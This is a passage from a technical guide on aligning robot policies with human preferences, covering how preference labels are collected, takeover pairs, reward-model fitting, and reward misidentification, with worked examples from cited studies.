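2. Hold its forward speed at zero but let the policy turn it. The robot settles in one direction, like a compass needle. If it keeps swinging, take the middle of the swing.
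3. Record that direction and the forward speed the policy asks for, and join the arrows from all squares into flowing lines.
4. Allow the robot to drive, start one run from every square, and count how often the paths cross each square. Show these counts as a heat map behind the lines.

A room of 10 m by 10 m has 1,600 such squares, so the method suits simulation better than a real robot.

The plot shows which side of a person the robot passes on, and whether it makes room early or swerves at the last moment, neither of which an average clearance shows. For the base policy, the lines ran fairly directly to the goal, and many passed beside the person. After alignment, they bent away from the person, and a new busy route appeared on the far side of an obstacle. The plot can also show places where neighbouring lines split to opposite sides of an obstacle, so that a small change in starting position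 sends the robot a different way.

This method has limits. Each plot describes one scene in which only the robot moves, so it can't show how the policy reacts to someone walking. The heat map weights every starting square equally, although a real robot may always start from the same charging station. The compass step works best for a policy that reacts only to what it senses now, because one that also uses past images might turn differently if it had driven to the square instead of being placed there.

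### Headroom

*Headroom* is the amount by which a measure could still improve. If a base policy collides in 2% of runs, no alignment method can lower the rate by more than two percentage points, and even that would be hard to detect. Gao and colleagues calculate that, with the usual statistical settings, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 runs per policy. By the same calculation, detecting a fall in collisions from 20% to 10% takes about 200 runs per policy, and a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300. A base policy with no collisions in 50 runs could still have a true collision rate of up to 5.8%.

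An unaligned policy can have more room to improve on some measures than on others. De Heuvel and colleagues' base policy had little room to improve its collision rate, but it could have kept much further from the person. Before seeing any results, developers should therefore use the profile to predict which measure alignment will change.

Preferences may not help a policy that can't do the task, even though it has plenty of room to improve. Yu and Qiu asked their four policies to put a pink block on a plate and remove the other blocks. Even after 100 demonstrations, two policies never succeeded in 20 attempts, one succeeded once and one twice. If a policy succeeds 5% of the time, only about one in ten random pairs of its runs includes a success. In the rest, people can only choose the less bad failure. Seneviratne and colleagues let their labellers mark a pair as "both bad", but left those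 answers out of the training data.

This rule has exceptions. Christiano and colleagues' simulated robot couldn't do a backflip at the start but learned to from human comparisons. People could reward partial attempts, though, and the robot could practise in simulation for as long as it needed. Developers of a real arm can rarely rely on unlimited practice, and more data of the right kind is usually a better first step. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, a policy trained only on demonstrations of setting a breakfast table never completed the task, while one that had first learned from about 1,700 hours of varied robot data sometimes did. Adding demonstrations doesn't always help much, though. When Liu and colleagues added human demonstrations of recovery to the training data, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from failed states rose only from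 15.6% to 17.8%.

Developers can run the base policy several times from almost the same start to see whether it sometimes does what people want. If it does, preference training can make that behaviour more common. Otherwise, they need another source of examples, such as alternative paths drawn by a program or a person.

### An example profile

The table describes a fictional delivery robot that learned from remote-controlled driving and steers by camera. It made 40 runs in each of five kinds of scene.

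| Scene | Arrived | Collided | Timed out | What the robot did | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 40 | 0 | 0 | Drove smoothly to the goal | None |
| Person standing | 39 | 0 | 1 | Typically passed at 0.35 m, but beyond 0.8 m in 9 runs | Preference |
| Person nearing the same doorway | 38 | 0 | 2 | Went first in 31 runs, waited in 7 | Preference |
| Person walking towards it | 33 | 5 | 2 | Turned aside before all 5 collisions, but too late | Unclear |
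| Glass wall | 12 | 26 | 2 | Hit the glass without slowing in all 26 collisions | Lack of skill |
| **All scenes** | **162** | **31** | **7** | | |

The robot sometimes leaves plenty of room when passing a standing person, and sometimes waits at a doorway, so it is capable of both. People can compare those runs with the others, and training can favour the ones they choose. The late turns are harder to explain. The policy may have copied drivers who turned late, or its camera and controller may be too slow to react to an approaching person. Repeating the scene with a slower walker would help separate these explanations.

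The robot showed no sign of detecting the glass wall. Preference labels that favour keeping a greater distance from obstacles won't fix that, but training on images of glass or adding an extra distance sensor might.

Preference training probably has less room to reduce collisions than the overall rate of 15.5% suggests, because 26 of the 31 collisions happened at the glass wall. If it removed all the others, the overall rate would fall only to 13%, while the rate in the four kinds of scene without glass would fall from 3.1% to zero. The developers should therefore report the glass scenes separately, and look for the main effect of alignment in clearance and in who goes first at the doorway.

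## Collecting the preferences

Once the profile is done, developers know which behaviour to ask people about. They then decide how much of a run the judge watches, which runs to pair, what to show, what to ask and whom to ask. Each choice can change the labels, which can in turn change the aligned policy.

### Whole runs or short segments

Judges can compare whole runs or short segments. A label on a segment applies to a small stretch of behaviour, but a label on a 60-second run doesn't show which second mattered, so the training program has to infer that from many labels. This difficulty is known as *credit assignment*. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on overall preferences between whole runs of a robot arm setting a table. In one run, the biggest jump in the model's score came near the end, when the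 arm hadn't just completed anything important.

Segments cause other problems. In *CLARIFY* (2025), they last 1.5 seconds, during which a mobile robot moving at half a metre per second covers 75 cm. That may not be enough to see whether it made room for someone early or swerved at the last moment. Torne and colleagues add that two segments may be hard to compare because they come from different stages of a task.

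*SENIOR* (2025) points out that programs which pick the pairs they are least certain about can end up choosing segments in which the robot hardly moves. It therefore selects segments with clear motion and pairs them so that the motions differ.

Preferences between short segments also fit the Bradley–Terry model less well when a segment's score is its reward summed over steps. Suppose the reward is higher the closer a robot is to its goal. A robot that idles beside the goal for two seconds then outscores one that drives well from across the room, but a person may prefer the good driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a 2022 study by Knox and colleagues in which people's choices between segments followed *regret*, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best available, more closely than summed reward. In a predictable environment,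 the two measures agree for whole runs that start and end in the same state.

### The same scene or different ones

The pairs in *EnQuery* shared a start, a goal and obstacles. *R2S-Eval* (2026), which ranks robot policies from videos, also compares only runs with the same task and starting configuration.

When the two runs being compared take place in different scenes, a preference label may reflect the scene more than the robot's behavior. For example, if one robot crosses an empty hall and another squeezes through a crowded doorway, most people will prefer the first run. A reward model could learn from this to favor empty halls, which doesn't help a policy that has to use the doorway.

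A simulator can restart the same scene as often as needed, but real scenes match only roughly because people and objects move between runs. When developers can't match scenes exactly, they can at least pair runs of the same kind, such as two head-on encounters in a corridor.

### What the judge sees

A video from above shows the gap between a robot and a person but not how it feels to have the robot pass, so de Heuvel and colleagues compared virtual reality with video. Automated judges often get even less information. RL-VLM-F gives a vision-language model only the final frame of each run, which may show that a mug reached the table but not how close it came to someone's face on the way. In *Robometer* (2026), a reward model trained on comparisons of robot trajectories was on average 27% more accurate than RL-VLM-F at ranking runs of different quality.

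*Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion* (2026) draws each path as coloured dots or shows it as a row of screenshots. A vision-language model rates each path out of 100 for how well it follows an instruction about style or distance from objects. Dots work for questions about the route but show little about speed or braking.

A display can also show too much. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared segments with each segment's total reward printed above the animation to help with close cases. Anyone who relies on that number teaches the robot the existing reward function again, although the comparisons were meant to capture what that function leaves out.

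### What to ask

*CLARIFY* told its judges the purpose of the task, such as turning a dial, and asked which segment achieved it better. Their answers measure task success. A developer who wants to know how comfortable people are around a robot has to ask a different question, such as which robot the judge would rather walk past.

A preference question can cover overall quality or a single aspect. *MAPL* (2026) has a language model label pairs of movements by a four-legged robot, with separate prompts for qualities such as stability and smoothness. It also lets the model call two movements equal.

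Judges can also rate how strongly they prefer one option. *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026) asked ten people to compare robot clips from two methods of collecting demonstrations, without telling them which method produced which clip. They answered on a scale from −100 to 100, with zero for no preference. The favoured method won 69.7% of all comparisons and 80.4% of those that weren't ties, which implies that about 13% of the answers were ties.

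Ties matter in training as well. *R2S-Eval* makes its vision-language model choose even when two options are tied, so those labels are noise. Torne and colleagues let people answer "equivalent" but drop those answers, which discards information. If people don't care whether a robot passes at 2 m or 3 m, labelling each option 50% would train the reward model to score the two passes equally.

### Who answers

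| Source of labels | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's users | They know what they want from it | Each has time for only a few labels |
| Paid annotators | They can label many pairs quickly | They don't have to live with the robot |
| Simulated judge | Researchers can repeat a test exactly | It follows a formula, not a person |
| Written rules | Anyone can read and check them | They miss whatever their author left out |
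| Vision-language model | It can label videos without people | It may have biases unrelated to the robot |
| Human takeovers | They come from supervised operation | They mostly cover failures |

Researchers sometimes do the labelling themselves, as in *CLARIFY*. They know the task well, but they also know what their method is supposed to achieve.

A *simulated judge*, or scripted teacher, stands in for people when researchers test a training method. The simplest kind picks the segment with the higher true reward. *B-Pref* (2021) made these judges less perfect by letting them choose at random when the rewards are close, give more weight to the end of a segment, skip a question, call two segments equal or choose the wrong segment by mistake.

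Results with simulated judges don't reliably carry over to human ones. *Preference Transformer* (2023) found that some existing methods did better with simulated labels than with human ones on easy tasks, and warned that tests with simulated labels can mislead. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one combination of methods did much worse with simulated labels than with human ones. Researchers therefore can't correct for the difference by assuming that simulated labels always make a method look better.

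Vision-language models can have biases that no person would. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) asked small models to compare pairs of images from robot-arm tasks. Their labels beat chance on most tasks, but on all four tasks from one benchmark, they chose the second image at least 80% of the time. If the better image comes second half the time, a model that picks the second image 80% of the time can be right at most 70% of the time. Developers can detect this bias by asking about each pair in both orders, then keep only the consistent answers.

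*PRIMT* (2025) compared labels from language models and vision-language models with those from human experts. Accuracy depended on how the two trajectories differed, so checking a model on one kind of pair doesn't show that it can label another kind accurately. For example, a model may distinguish a dropped cup from a placed one but not a 40 cm pass from a 60 cm pass.

### Turning takeovers into pairs

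When a person takes control of a robot, the policy was about to do one thing and the person does another. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, turned such moments into preference pairs on a real robot arm:

1. Twice a second, the policy proposes its next 30 actions, which cover 1.5 seconds. A headset draws the proposed path in the operator's view of the workspace.
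2. If the path looks wrong, the operator holds a trigger and steers the arm.
3. The policy keeps making proposals from the arm's current state, but the arm doesn't carry them out.
4. When a proposal looks acceptable, the operator releases the trigger and the policy resumes control. The system leaves out this last proposal, because the operator accepted it.
5. Each earlier proposal becomes the rejected half of a pair. The next 30 actions that the arm carried out from the same state become the preferred half.

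Suppose a takeover lasts two seconds and starts just as a proposal arrives. The policy makes four proposals in that time and the operator accepts the last, which leaves three pairs. Both sides of each pair start from exactly the same state, which isn't possible with two separate runs on a real robot.

The operator can intervene early, after seeing a bad proposal, or late, after seeing the arm go wrong. Jiang and colleagues collected five episodes of each kind of intervention per task. They then trained policies either to imitate the corrections or on preferences for the corrections over the rejected proposals. The table gives average success over four tasks, with 25 runs per task.

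| Corrections used | Imitation | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Five late episodes | 37% | 31% |
| Five early episodes | 40% | 54% |
| Two early and three late | 52% | 12% |

Early corrections helped preference training most, possibly because late corrections include movements that undo a mistake, such as backing away from a missed object. When nothing had gone wrong, policies trained on late corrections made such movements about ten times as often. Mixing early and late corrections worked best for imitation but made preference training collapse, and Jiang and colleagues didn't establish why. A developer who adds old takeover recordings to a new preference dataset could therefore make the policy worse.

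*PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) records a human takeover first, then has the policy generate the actions it would have taken from the same states, so it doesn't need a live preview. Each pair compares ten human actions, which span a third of a second, with ten of the policy's. A new pair starts at every step, so a two-second takeover with 60 actions gives 51 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, so they carry far less information than 51 separate judgements.

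Tang and colleagues tested a robot arm on inserting Ethernet, USB, SATA and charger connectors. For each task they collected 50 episodes, each with two to five seconds of human control. They trained a model to score actions and used its scores to steer the base policy without changing the policy's network. Successes rose from 138 to 181 of 200 runs (69% to 90.5%). Fine-tuning the base policy to imitate the same human control gave 84.5%. When they randomly swapped the preferred and rejected labels within pairs, success fell to 63.5%, so the gain depended on which half of each pair was labeled preferred.

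In takeover pairs, the preferred half comes from a person and the rejected half from the policy, so a model can tell them apart by the style of movement without learning what the policy did wrong. Tang and colleagues suspect that this happened when they let their model compare actions across time, which cut the success rate to 77%. Their final design scores each action separately. Longer pairs are also less fair comparisons, because the person sees what is happening and adjusts, while the policy's ten actions all come from one observation.

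*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to automated driving, with a rule-based program in place of human drivers. The program has perfect knowledge of the simulated traffic and takes over for two seconds if it predicts a collision or if its steering differs from the policy's by more than a set amount. Its action counts as preferred. The starting policy completed 25.4% of test routes on time and without violations. One round of imitation raised this to 29.8%, preference training alone to 33.2%, and imitation followed by preference training to 34.9%. These labels reflect the program's driving style, and a steering difference counts against the policy even when both choices are safe.

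*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gets more labels from each human takeover by predicting where the robot would have gone. The method assumes that the person would make the same correction at each of the next few predicted states. If a car is drifting towards a wall, steering left is correct now and probably still correct a moment later. Further ahead, the same steering might take the car into the next lane. The predictions therefore have to extend far enough to include the dangerous states without extending so far that the labels become wrong.

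### What is lost when people only correct failures

A takeover at least shows the robot an alternative, whereas an emergency stop shows only that it should not have continued. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) illustrates the problem with a simulated lander whose supervisor stops it when it descends too fast near the ground. The lander can avoid every stop by landing gently or by never approaching the ground, and a policy that learned only to avoid stops stayed in the air. A delivery robot could likewise learn to avoid stops by waiting in empty corridors.

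Pronovost and colleagues fix this by also keeping the new policy close to the base policy, which has already partly learned the task. Tang and colleagues' results also suggest that safeguards help. Their full method uses demonstrations of normal work to discourage unnecessary changes, and limits how strongly the scores can change an action. When they used takeover pairs without either safeguard, they had to weaken the steering to keep the robot stable, and the success rate was 69%, no better than the base policy's.

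The absence of a takeover is also hard to interpret. Someone who doesn't intervene when a robot passes at 50 cm may be comfortable, or may be annoyed but not enough to grab the controls. Takeovers therefore give little information about which of two acceptable runs people prefer, and developers need that information to improve comfort.

Human corrections can also be poor. *Q-OIL* (2026) analysed real human interventions on robot arms and found that they were often not the best available action and could move away from what the policy was learning. Treating every human action as preferred builds these mistakes into the labels.

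### A test of rules against human labels

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*, replaced human judges with written rules for a robot in a crowd. They cut segments from recorded runs in a simulator, in which the robot had reached its goal 76.2% of the time and collided 23.6% of the time. They then drew 2,000 random pairs and labelled each one with a probability:

1. If only one segment contains a collision with a pedestrian, the other is preferred with probability 0.9.
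2. Otherwise, the segment that makes more progress towards the goal gets 0.7. If progress is equal, each gets 0.5.
3. In the cases under rule 2, the program shifts the probability by up to 0.1 against the segment that spends more time dangerously close to pedestrians.

The third rule is weak because proximity can decide the preference only if the two segments make exactly equal progress. If neither segment has a collision, and segment A gets 1 cm further than segment B but stays too close to someone throughout, A's probability falls from 0.7 to no less than 0.6, so the label still favours A.

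The pairs are random, so the two segments usually come from different scenes. A robot in open space makes more progress than one in a crowd, so some labels will favour a segment because its scene was easier.

Chen and colleagues fitted a reward model to these labels and compared it with a handwritten reward, a reward learned from human labels and one from a method designed to tolerate wrong labels. They trained policies with each reward using three offline reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn from recorded data without new driving. They then tested each policy in 500 runs among six simulated pedestrians.

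| Learner | Source of reward | Success | Collision | Timeout | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Handwritten | 93.4% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 11.95 s |
| IQL | Human labels | 93.2% | 6.8% | 0% | 11.10 s |
| IQL | Noise-tolerant method | 92.2% | 7.8% | 0% | 11.06 s |
| IQL | Rule labels | 94.6% | 5.4% | 0% | 11.37 s |
| CQL | Handwritten | 36.4% | 63.6% | 0% | 11.05 s |
| CQL | Human labels | 82.6% | 17.4% | 0% | 10.86 s |
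| CQL | Noise-tolerant method | 86.2% | 13.8% | 0% | 10.75 s |
| CQL | Rule labels | 95.4% | 4.6% | 0% | 11.18 s |
| TD3BC | Handwritten | 82.4% | 13.0% | 4.6% | 13.70 s |
| TD3BC | Human labels | 62.2% | 7.0% | 30.8% | 16.74 s |
| TD3BC | Noise-tolerant method | 79.0% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 14.63 s |
| TD3BC | Rule labels | 90.6% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 11.90 s |

With IQL, the source of the reward hardly mattered. Human labels led to 34 collisions and rule labels to 27, a gap that could easily be due to chance. With CQL, the gap was far larger, with 87 collisions for human labels and 23 for rule labels.

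With TD3BC, the policy trained on human labels had 35 collisions and the one trained on rules had 37, but the human-label policy ran out of time in 154 runs, compared with 10 for the rule-based policy. It also had more collisions for every 100 arrivals, about 11 compared with 8. The collision rate alone would have made human labels look slightly safer.

The human labels alone can't have caused those timeouts, because the same source of reward produced none with IQL or CQL. The handwritten reward's collision rate also varied across learners, from 6.2% to 63.6%. Comparing label sources with only one learner could therefore have led to very different conclusions, depending on which learner was used.

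Chen and colleagues take the human-label method from earlier work and don't describe who gave the labels or what question the labelers were asked, so the results don't show that rule-based labels are better than human labels in general. They also ran the rule-based IQL policy on a real TurtleBot4, which passed five pedestrians and reached its goal without a collision, but they didn't run the other policies on the robot.

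### When the labelling rule is also the test

The *SPLC* rules put collisions first and progress second, and the test counts collisions and arrivals, so a policy that learns from these rules is learning what the test measures. People labelling the same pairs might also have cared whether the robot cut someone off, and a policy that followed their preferences could score lower on this test as a result.

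The collision results are still useful, since almost everyone wants robots to avoid hitting people. They show that the reward model and the learner preserved the rules' first priority, which the handwritten reward didn't achieve with CQL. Chen and colleagues also conclude that their rules capture social norms better than human labels do, but their results can't support this because they measured neither clearance nor pedestrians' opinions.

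*EnQuery* has the same limitation. Its labels always favoured greater distance, so the increase in distance after alignment shows that the training worked, but not that anyone wants a robot to stay 3.2 m away.

To avoid a circular test, developers need a measure that played no part in the labelling. They could show people videos of the aligned and baseline policies, without saying which is which, and ask which they prefer, or measure whether pedestrians have to change course. If they use rules to label pairs and save labour, they can also have people label a few hundred of the same pairs and report how often the people and the rules agree.

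### When people disagree

Suppose half of a robot's users want it to keep a wide distance when passing, and the other half want it to hurry. If a developer pools their labels, each option wins half the time, and a Bradley–Terry reward model gives both the same score, although every user has a preference. If the split is 70 to 30, the model learns the majority's preference and the robot does not accommodate the minority.

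Training a separate policy for each user would avoid this, but each user gives few labels, and developers would have to test every policy for safety. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* proposes a compromise called PREC, which learns a small number of reward models, each for a group of similar users. Users mark single segments as good or bad instead of comparing pairs. The method works in four steps:

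1. Train a network to predict how the robot's state will change, using everyone's trajectories but none of their labels. This gives all the reward models a shared description of the robot's behaviour.
2. Assign each user to the reward model that best explains their labels.
3. Retrain each reward model, mainly on the labels of its own users. The others' labels get a small weight, which keeps a small group's model from depending on very few labels.
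4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then train one policy for each reward model.

The test had 30 simulated users and four simulated walking robots. Each user put different weights on three qualities, such as stability, steady direction and keeping to a target speed, and labelled 50 or 100 segments. The researchers compared policies on the users' average satisfaction, the average among the least satisfied 30%, and a measure that penalises unequal results. On all three measures, three or five shared reward models did better than either a single pooled model or one model per user. The pattern mostly held when the researchers added errors that changed 16% or 28% of the labels.

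Separate models for each user might do better with more labels. The test is also circular, because the same formula produced each user's labels and measured their satisfaction. Real people may not fall into three or five groups, and may want different things on different days.

Torne and colleagues address a different kind of conflict, between qualities that one person cares about. In one of their tasks, a robot arm moves toast from a tray to a plate. In one run the arm may use its gripper's fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, while in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. In their method, Freeform Preference Learning, a person views two whole runs side by side, names the qualities that matter, and judges which run is better on each. The reward model takes the name of a quality as input, so it can score the same run high on hygiene and low on speed.

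For the toast task, people compared 295 pairs and gave nearly 1,500 labels under 41 names, many of them synonyms. Each label took a little over half as long as a single overall judgement, because one viewing produced about five labels. In the shorts-folding task, people first concentrated on whether each fold happened at all, then on wrinkles and alignment as the robot improved.

Across four real tasks, the method succeeded in 75% of runs. Policies trained on a single overall preference succeeded in 33% with the same number of pairs, and in 34% when people gave a similar number of labels. But people chose the qualities freely only in the toast task, and the researchers fixed them in advance for the other three. In the toast task, the method succeeded in 14 of 20 runs, against 2 of 20 for overall preferences with a similar number of labels. In a simulated task of placing two objects in the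 right boxes, the gap was much smaller, at 84% against 79%.

Labelling each quality separately doesn't determine how much each should count. Torne and colleagues leave that decision until the robot is in use, when someone sets a target score for each quality in the policy's instructions. Two users who agree that one run was faster and the other more careful can therefore ask the same policy for different behaviour, but if both are present, someone still has to choose which behaviour to ask for.

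## Training a reward model and retraining the policy on it

Developers can use labelled pairs to train a reward model that predicts the labels, then retrain the policy to score highly on that model. They can use one reward model to retrain several policies, and can examine its scores before any robot acts on them. Training a separate reward model also adds a risk, because the model can predict the labels well and still reward the wrong behaviour.

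### Fitting the reward model

The reward model takes a state and an action and outputs a number. The sum of these numbers over a run is the run's score, and the Bradley–Terry model turns two such scores into a predicted choice. Training adjusts the network to reduce the *cross-entropy loss*, which for one pair is

loss = −log P(the run the person chose)

The earlier scores of 2 for the wide pass and 1 for the close pass gave the wide pass a 73% chance of being chosen. The loss is 0.31 if the person picked the wide pass and 1.31 if they picked the close one. A model that gives every run the same score has a loss of 0.69 on every pair, so a loss near 0.69 on pairs held back from training means the model has learned nothing useful. For each pair, training raises the chosen run's score and lowers the other's, with a bigger change when the prediction was further off.

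Some labels are probabilities, such as 50% for a tie. If the label gives the first run a probability q of being preferred, and the model predicts P, the loss becomes

loss = −q log P − (1 − q) log(1 − P)

The labels only weakly constrain the size of the scores. If they never contradict each other, the model can always reduce the loss by spreading the scores further apart, so 20 and 10 fit better than 2 and 1. A large gap may therefore reflect long training rather than a strong human preference, so developers often *normalise* the output by subtracting its average over many recorded steps and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread.

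Normalising can change which run scores higher if the runs differ in length. Suppose the wide pass takes 60 steps at 0.10 each, for a total of 6.0, and the close pass takes 50 steps at 0.11 each, for a total of 5.5. If the developers subtract an average of 0.10 from every step, the wide pass scores 0 and the close pass scores 0.5. They should check that the normalised model still ranks the held-back pairs correctly.

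### Combining it with the task reward

A policy trained only on the learned score may forget its task, since the labels may say nothing about reaching the goal. A common remedy is to mix the learned score R with the original task reward r:

r* = λR + (1 − λ)r

The weight λ ranges from 0, where the preferences have no effect, to 1, where the task reward has no effect. Developers then retrain the policy on r* with reinforcement learning.

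The value of λ means little unless both scales are known. De Heuvel and colleagues used λ = 0.06 in *EnQuery*, with a learned score normalised to a standard deviation of 1, so a step that scores one standard deviation above average adds 0.06 points. A collision subtracts 0.94 × 1.2, or about 1.13 points. Without discounting, 19 such steps, or just under four seconds of driving, outweigh the collision penalty, even though the preferences nominally have only 6% of the weight. The main deterrent against collisions is still losing the 20 points for reaching the goal.

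If the learned score had a standard deviation of 10, the same balance would need a λ of about 0.006. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it would need 0.39. The task reward's scale matters just as much. In another project from the same laboratory, the robot loses 1,000 points for a collision. With λ = 0.06, it would need more than 15,000 good steps to outweigh that penalty, but its runs last at most 300 steps. Readers therefore need to know the size of the rewards as well as λ to judge how much the preferences count.

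### *EnQuery* from start to finish

The base policy in *EnQuery* always gives the same action in the same state, so running it twice from one start produces the same path. De Heuvel and colleagues therefore trained their four variants on the task reward with an added penalty for choosing actions similar to the others'. The penalty shrank near the goal, where all four had to converge. Some variants began driving in loops, so the reward also penalizes paths that cross themselves.

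The four policies reached the goal in 91% of runs on average, compared with 94% for the base policy. A slightly stronger push for variety made the success rate drop quickly. This limits how different the options in a pair can be, because a policy that takes very unusual paths may no longer reach the goal.

The researchers then followed these steps:

1. Run the four policies in the same scene and pick two of the paths at random, leaving out paths with loops or collisions.
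2. Label the path that stayed farther from the person as preferred.
3. Fit a reward model to 15 or 60 such choices and normalise it.
4. Take the stored record of the base policy's training, which lists states, actions and rewards, and replace each reward with r*.
5. Update the base policy on this relabelled record in rounds of 10,000 updates. Test the success rate after each round and keep the best version.

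With relabelling, the robot does no new driving during alignment, which saves time and avoids collisions. But the policy can only learn from behaviour already in the record. If the base policy had never taken a wide path around a person, the record would contain little evidence about where such a path leads.

For comparison, de Heuvel and colleagues also trained reward models on four-second segments that the base policy had driven in different scenes. They repeated each alignment ten times with different labels and tested each resulting policy in 100 runs.

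| Policy | Average closest approach | Arrived | Collided | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1.2 m | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Whole paths, 15 pairs | 3.2 m | 89.8% | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| Whole paths, 60 pairs | 2.1 m | 92.4% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Segments, 15 pairs | 2.5 m | 93.9% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| Segments, 60 pairs | 2.7 m | 86.8% | 3.6% | 9.6% |

The increase in distance is large and appears with every set of labels. The fall in collisions is much less certain, because the researchers ran the base policy only 100 times. Six collisions in 100 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 12% for the true rate. All four aligned rates lie inside that range, so the base policy may have been no more dangerous than the others. The four comparisons are also not independent evidence of a fall, since they all use the same 100 base policy runs.

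The drop in arrivals from 94% to 89.8% could also be due to chance. The rise in timeouts is better supported, because a policy with no timeouts in 100 runs is unlikely to have a true timeout rate above about 4%, and the policies aligned on 15 whole-path pairs timed out in 6.8% of runs.

De Heuvel and colleagues suggest that timeouts rose because the robot took longer routes. That can't be the whole explanation, because the robot could drive 50 m in the 100 seconds allowed and its goals were at most 10 m away. Another possibility is that waiting earned more reward than driving to the goal through places with average scores. Reaching a goal 10 m away takes about 100 steps, so the goal reward is worth about 2.5 points when discounted to the start of the run. A robot that waits indefinitely in a place scoring one standard deviation above average collects about 3.0 points, and the timeout penalty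 at step 500 is discounted to almost nothing. Watching the timed-out runs would show whether the robot was waiting or wandering.

With so few labels, training on whole paths gave the greatest distance, the result the researchers wanted. Someone choosing a robot might still prefer the policy trained on 15 pairs of segments, because it doubled the distance to 2.5 m and arrived about as often as the base policy.

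### When the reward model learns the wrong cause

A person may prefer one run because the robot kept its distance, but the preferred run will usually differ in other ways too, for example by being longer, including more turning or passing on the left. If these features occur together often enough in the pairs, a reward model can predict the labels from any of them. The retrained policy may then turn more without keeping more distance. Researchers call this *reward misidentification* or *causal confusion*.

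*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested how serious the problem is when data are plentiful. The researchers used simulated robot arms that had to reach a point, feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward, which a program used to label 52,326 pairs of runs without error. The researchers fitted a reward model to these labels, trained a new policy on the model's scores alone, and compared it with a policy trained on the true reward.

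| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded runs approached the mouth from the front. Moving the spoon forward almost always brought it closer, so the reward model learned to reward forward movement instead of closeness. The policy trained on that reward model moved the spoon towards the mouth and on past the person's head. In the recorded runs of the reaching task, fast-moving arms had done slightly better, and the new policy folded the arm and spun it as fast as it could.

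The reward model was highly accurate only on pairs like those in training. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores highest, which drove the arms into states that the recorded runs had hardly visited. The reward model gave the spinning arm an average score of 45 and the arm trained on the true reward only 3.4. The fault was therefore in the learned reward, and a better algorithm for training the policy would not have fixed it.

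Tien and colleagues then changed the conditions one at a time. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy. It didn't help with feeding, because the model needed the misleading input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Errors in the labels made policies much worse, sometimes without lowering the reward model's accuracy on new pairs. One model with a validation accuracy of 99.5% produced a worse policy than another with 98.5%.

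Hiding information from the reward model reduced performance the most. When the reward model had no information about the food, the success rate in feeding fell to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy missing the same information succeeded 99% of the time when it learned from the true reward. So a reward model needs information about whatever people were judging, even if the policy can manage without it. For instance, if people prefer a robot to slow down near children, a reward model that receives only laser distances may be unable to tell a child from a chair.

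Increasing the dataset from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised the success rate from 5.7% to 60.3% in feeding, but only from zero to 1.3% in scratching. Fifty rounds of collecting new labels on the policy's latest runs didn't solve the reaching task. The researchers also tried penalising the policy for entering states unlike those in the recorded runs, but it learned to exploit the penalty too, and performed worse.

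These tests are harsher than most alignment work because the policies were trained from scratch without a task reward, while *EnQuery* started from a working policy and kept the task reward. But the same confusion could still affect the part of behaviour that the preferences are meant to change.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid worlds to study reward confusion in models that learn only from recorded runs. In three of them, an agent walks to a goal while holding a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recorded runs where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, still water coincides with success. A reward model can therefore learn to reward still water, and a policy can earn that reward by standing still anywhere.

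Their remedy is to choose comparisons more carefully. The method keeps a list of runs ranked from best to worst and picks the next run whose place in the list should be most informative for the reward model. A few comparisons then place that run, which gives a preference between it and every other run on the list. In a world with lava to avoid, the method's average return was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for standard preference learning. The researchers trained each method only five times and call the statistical evidence not particularly strong. They also kept the rate of labeling errors low, but one wrong answer in a sorted list can produce many wrong pairs.

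The methods differed in how often they failed outright. With the same method and task, some training runs learned the real goal and others learned the false one. Developers can check for this with little extra work by fitting several reward models from different random starting weights, retraining a policy on each and comparing how the policies behave. If one policy keeps its distance and another drives in arcs, the labels don't determine what the reward should be.

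Other signs during retraining are that the learned score keeps rising while success or clearance gets worse, or that the reward model ranks the new policy's runs above recorded runs that people consider excellent. Training a small classifier to distinguish states in the labelled runs from states the new policy visits also helps. If the classifier can do this easily, the reward model is scoring situations for which it had no examples. Tien and colleagues used a classifier to estimate the difference between the two sets of states, and in the feeding task it was about ten times greater when the reward model lacked information about the food.

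Developers can also change one input at a time and see how the score changes. The score should fall when they move a simulated person closer to the robot's path, and stay about the same when they mirror the scene, unless people prefer one side. In the feeding task, this test would have shown that the score kept rising after the spoon had passed the mouth. The most direct check is to show people the new policy's runs beside the old one's, because the reward model is least reliable on the new runs.

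### Rewards learned from camera images

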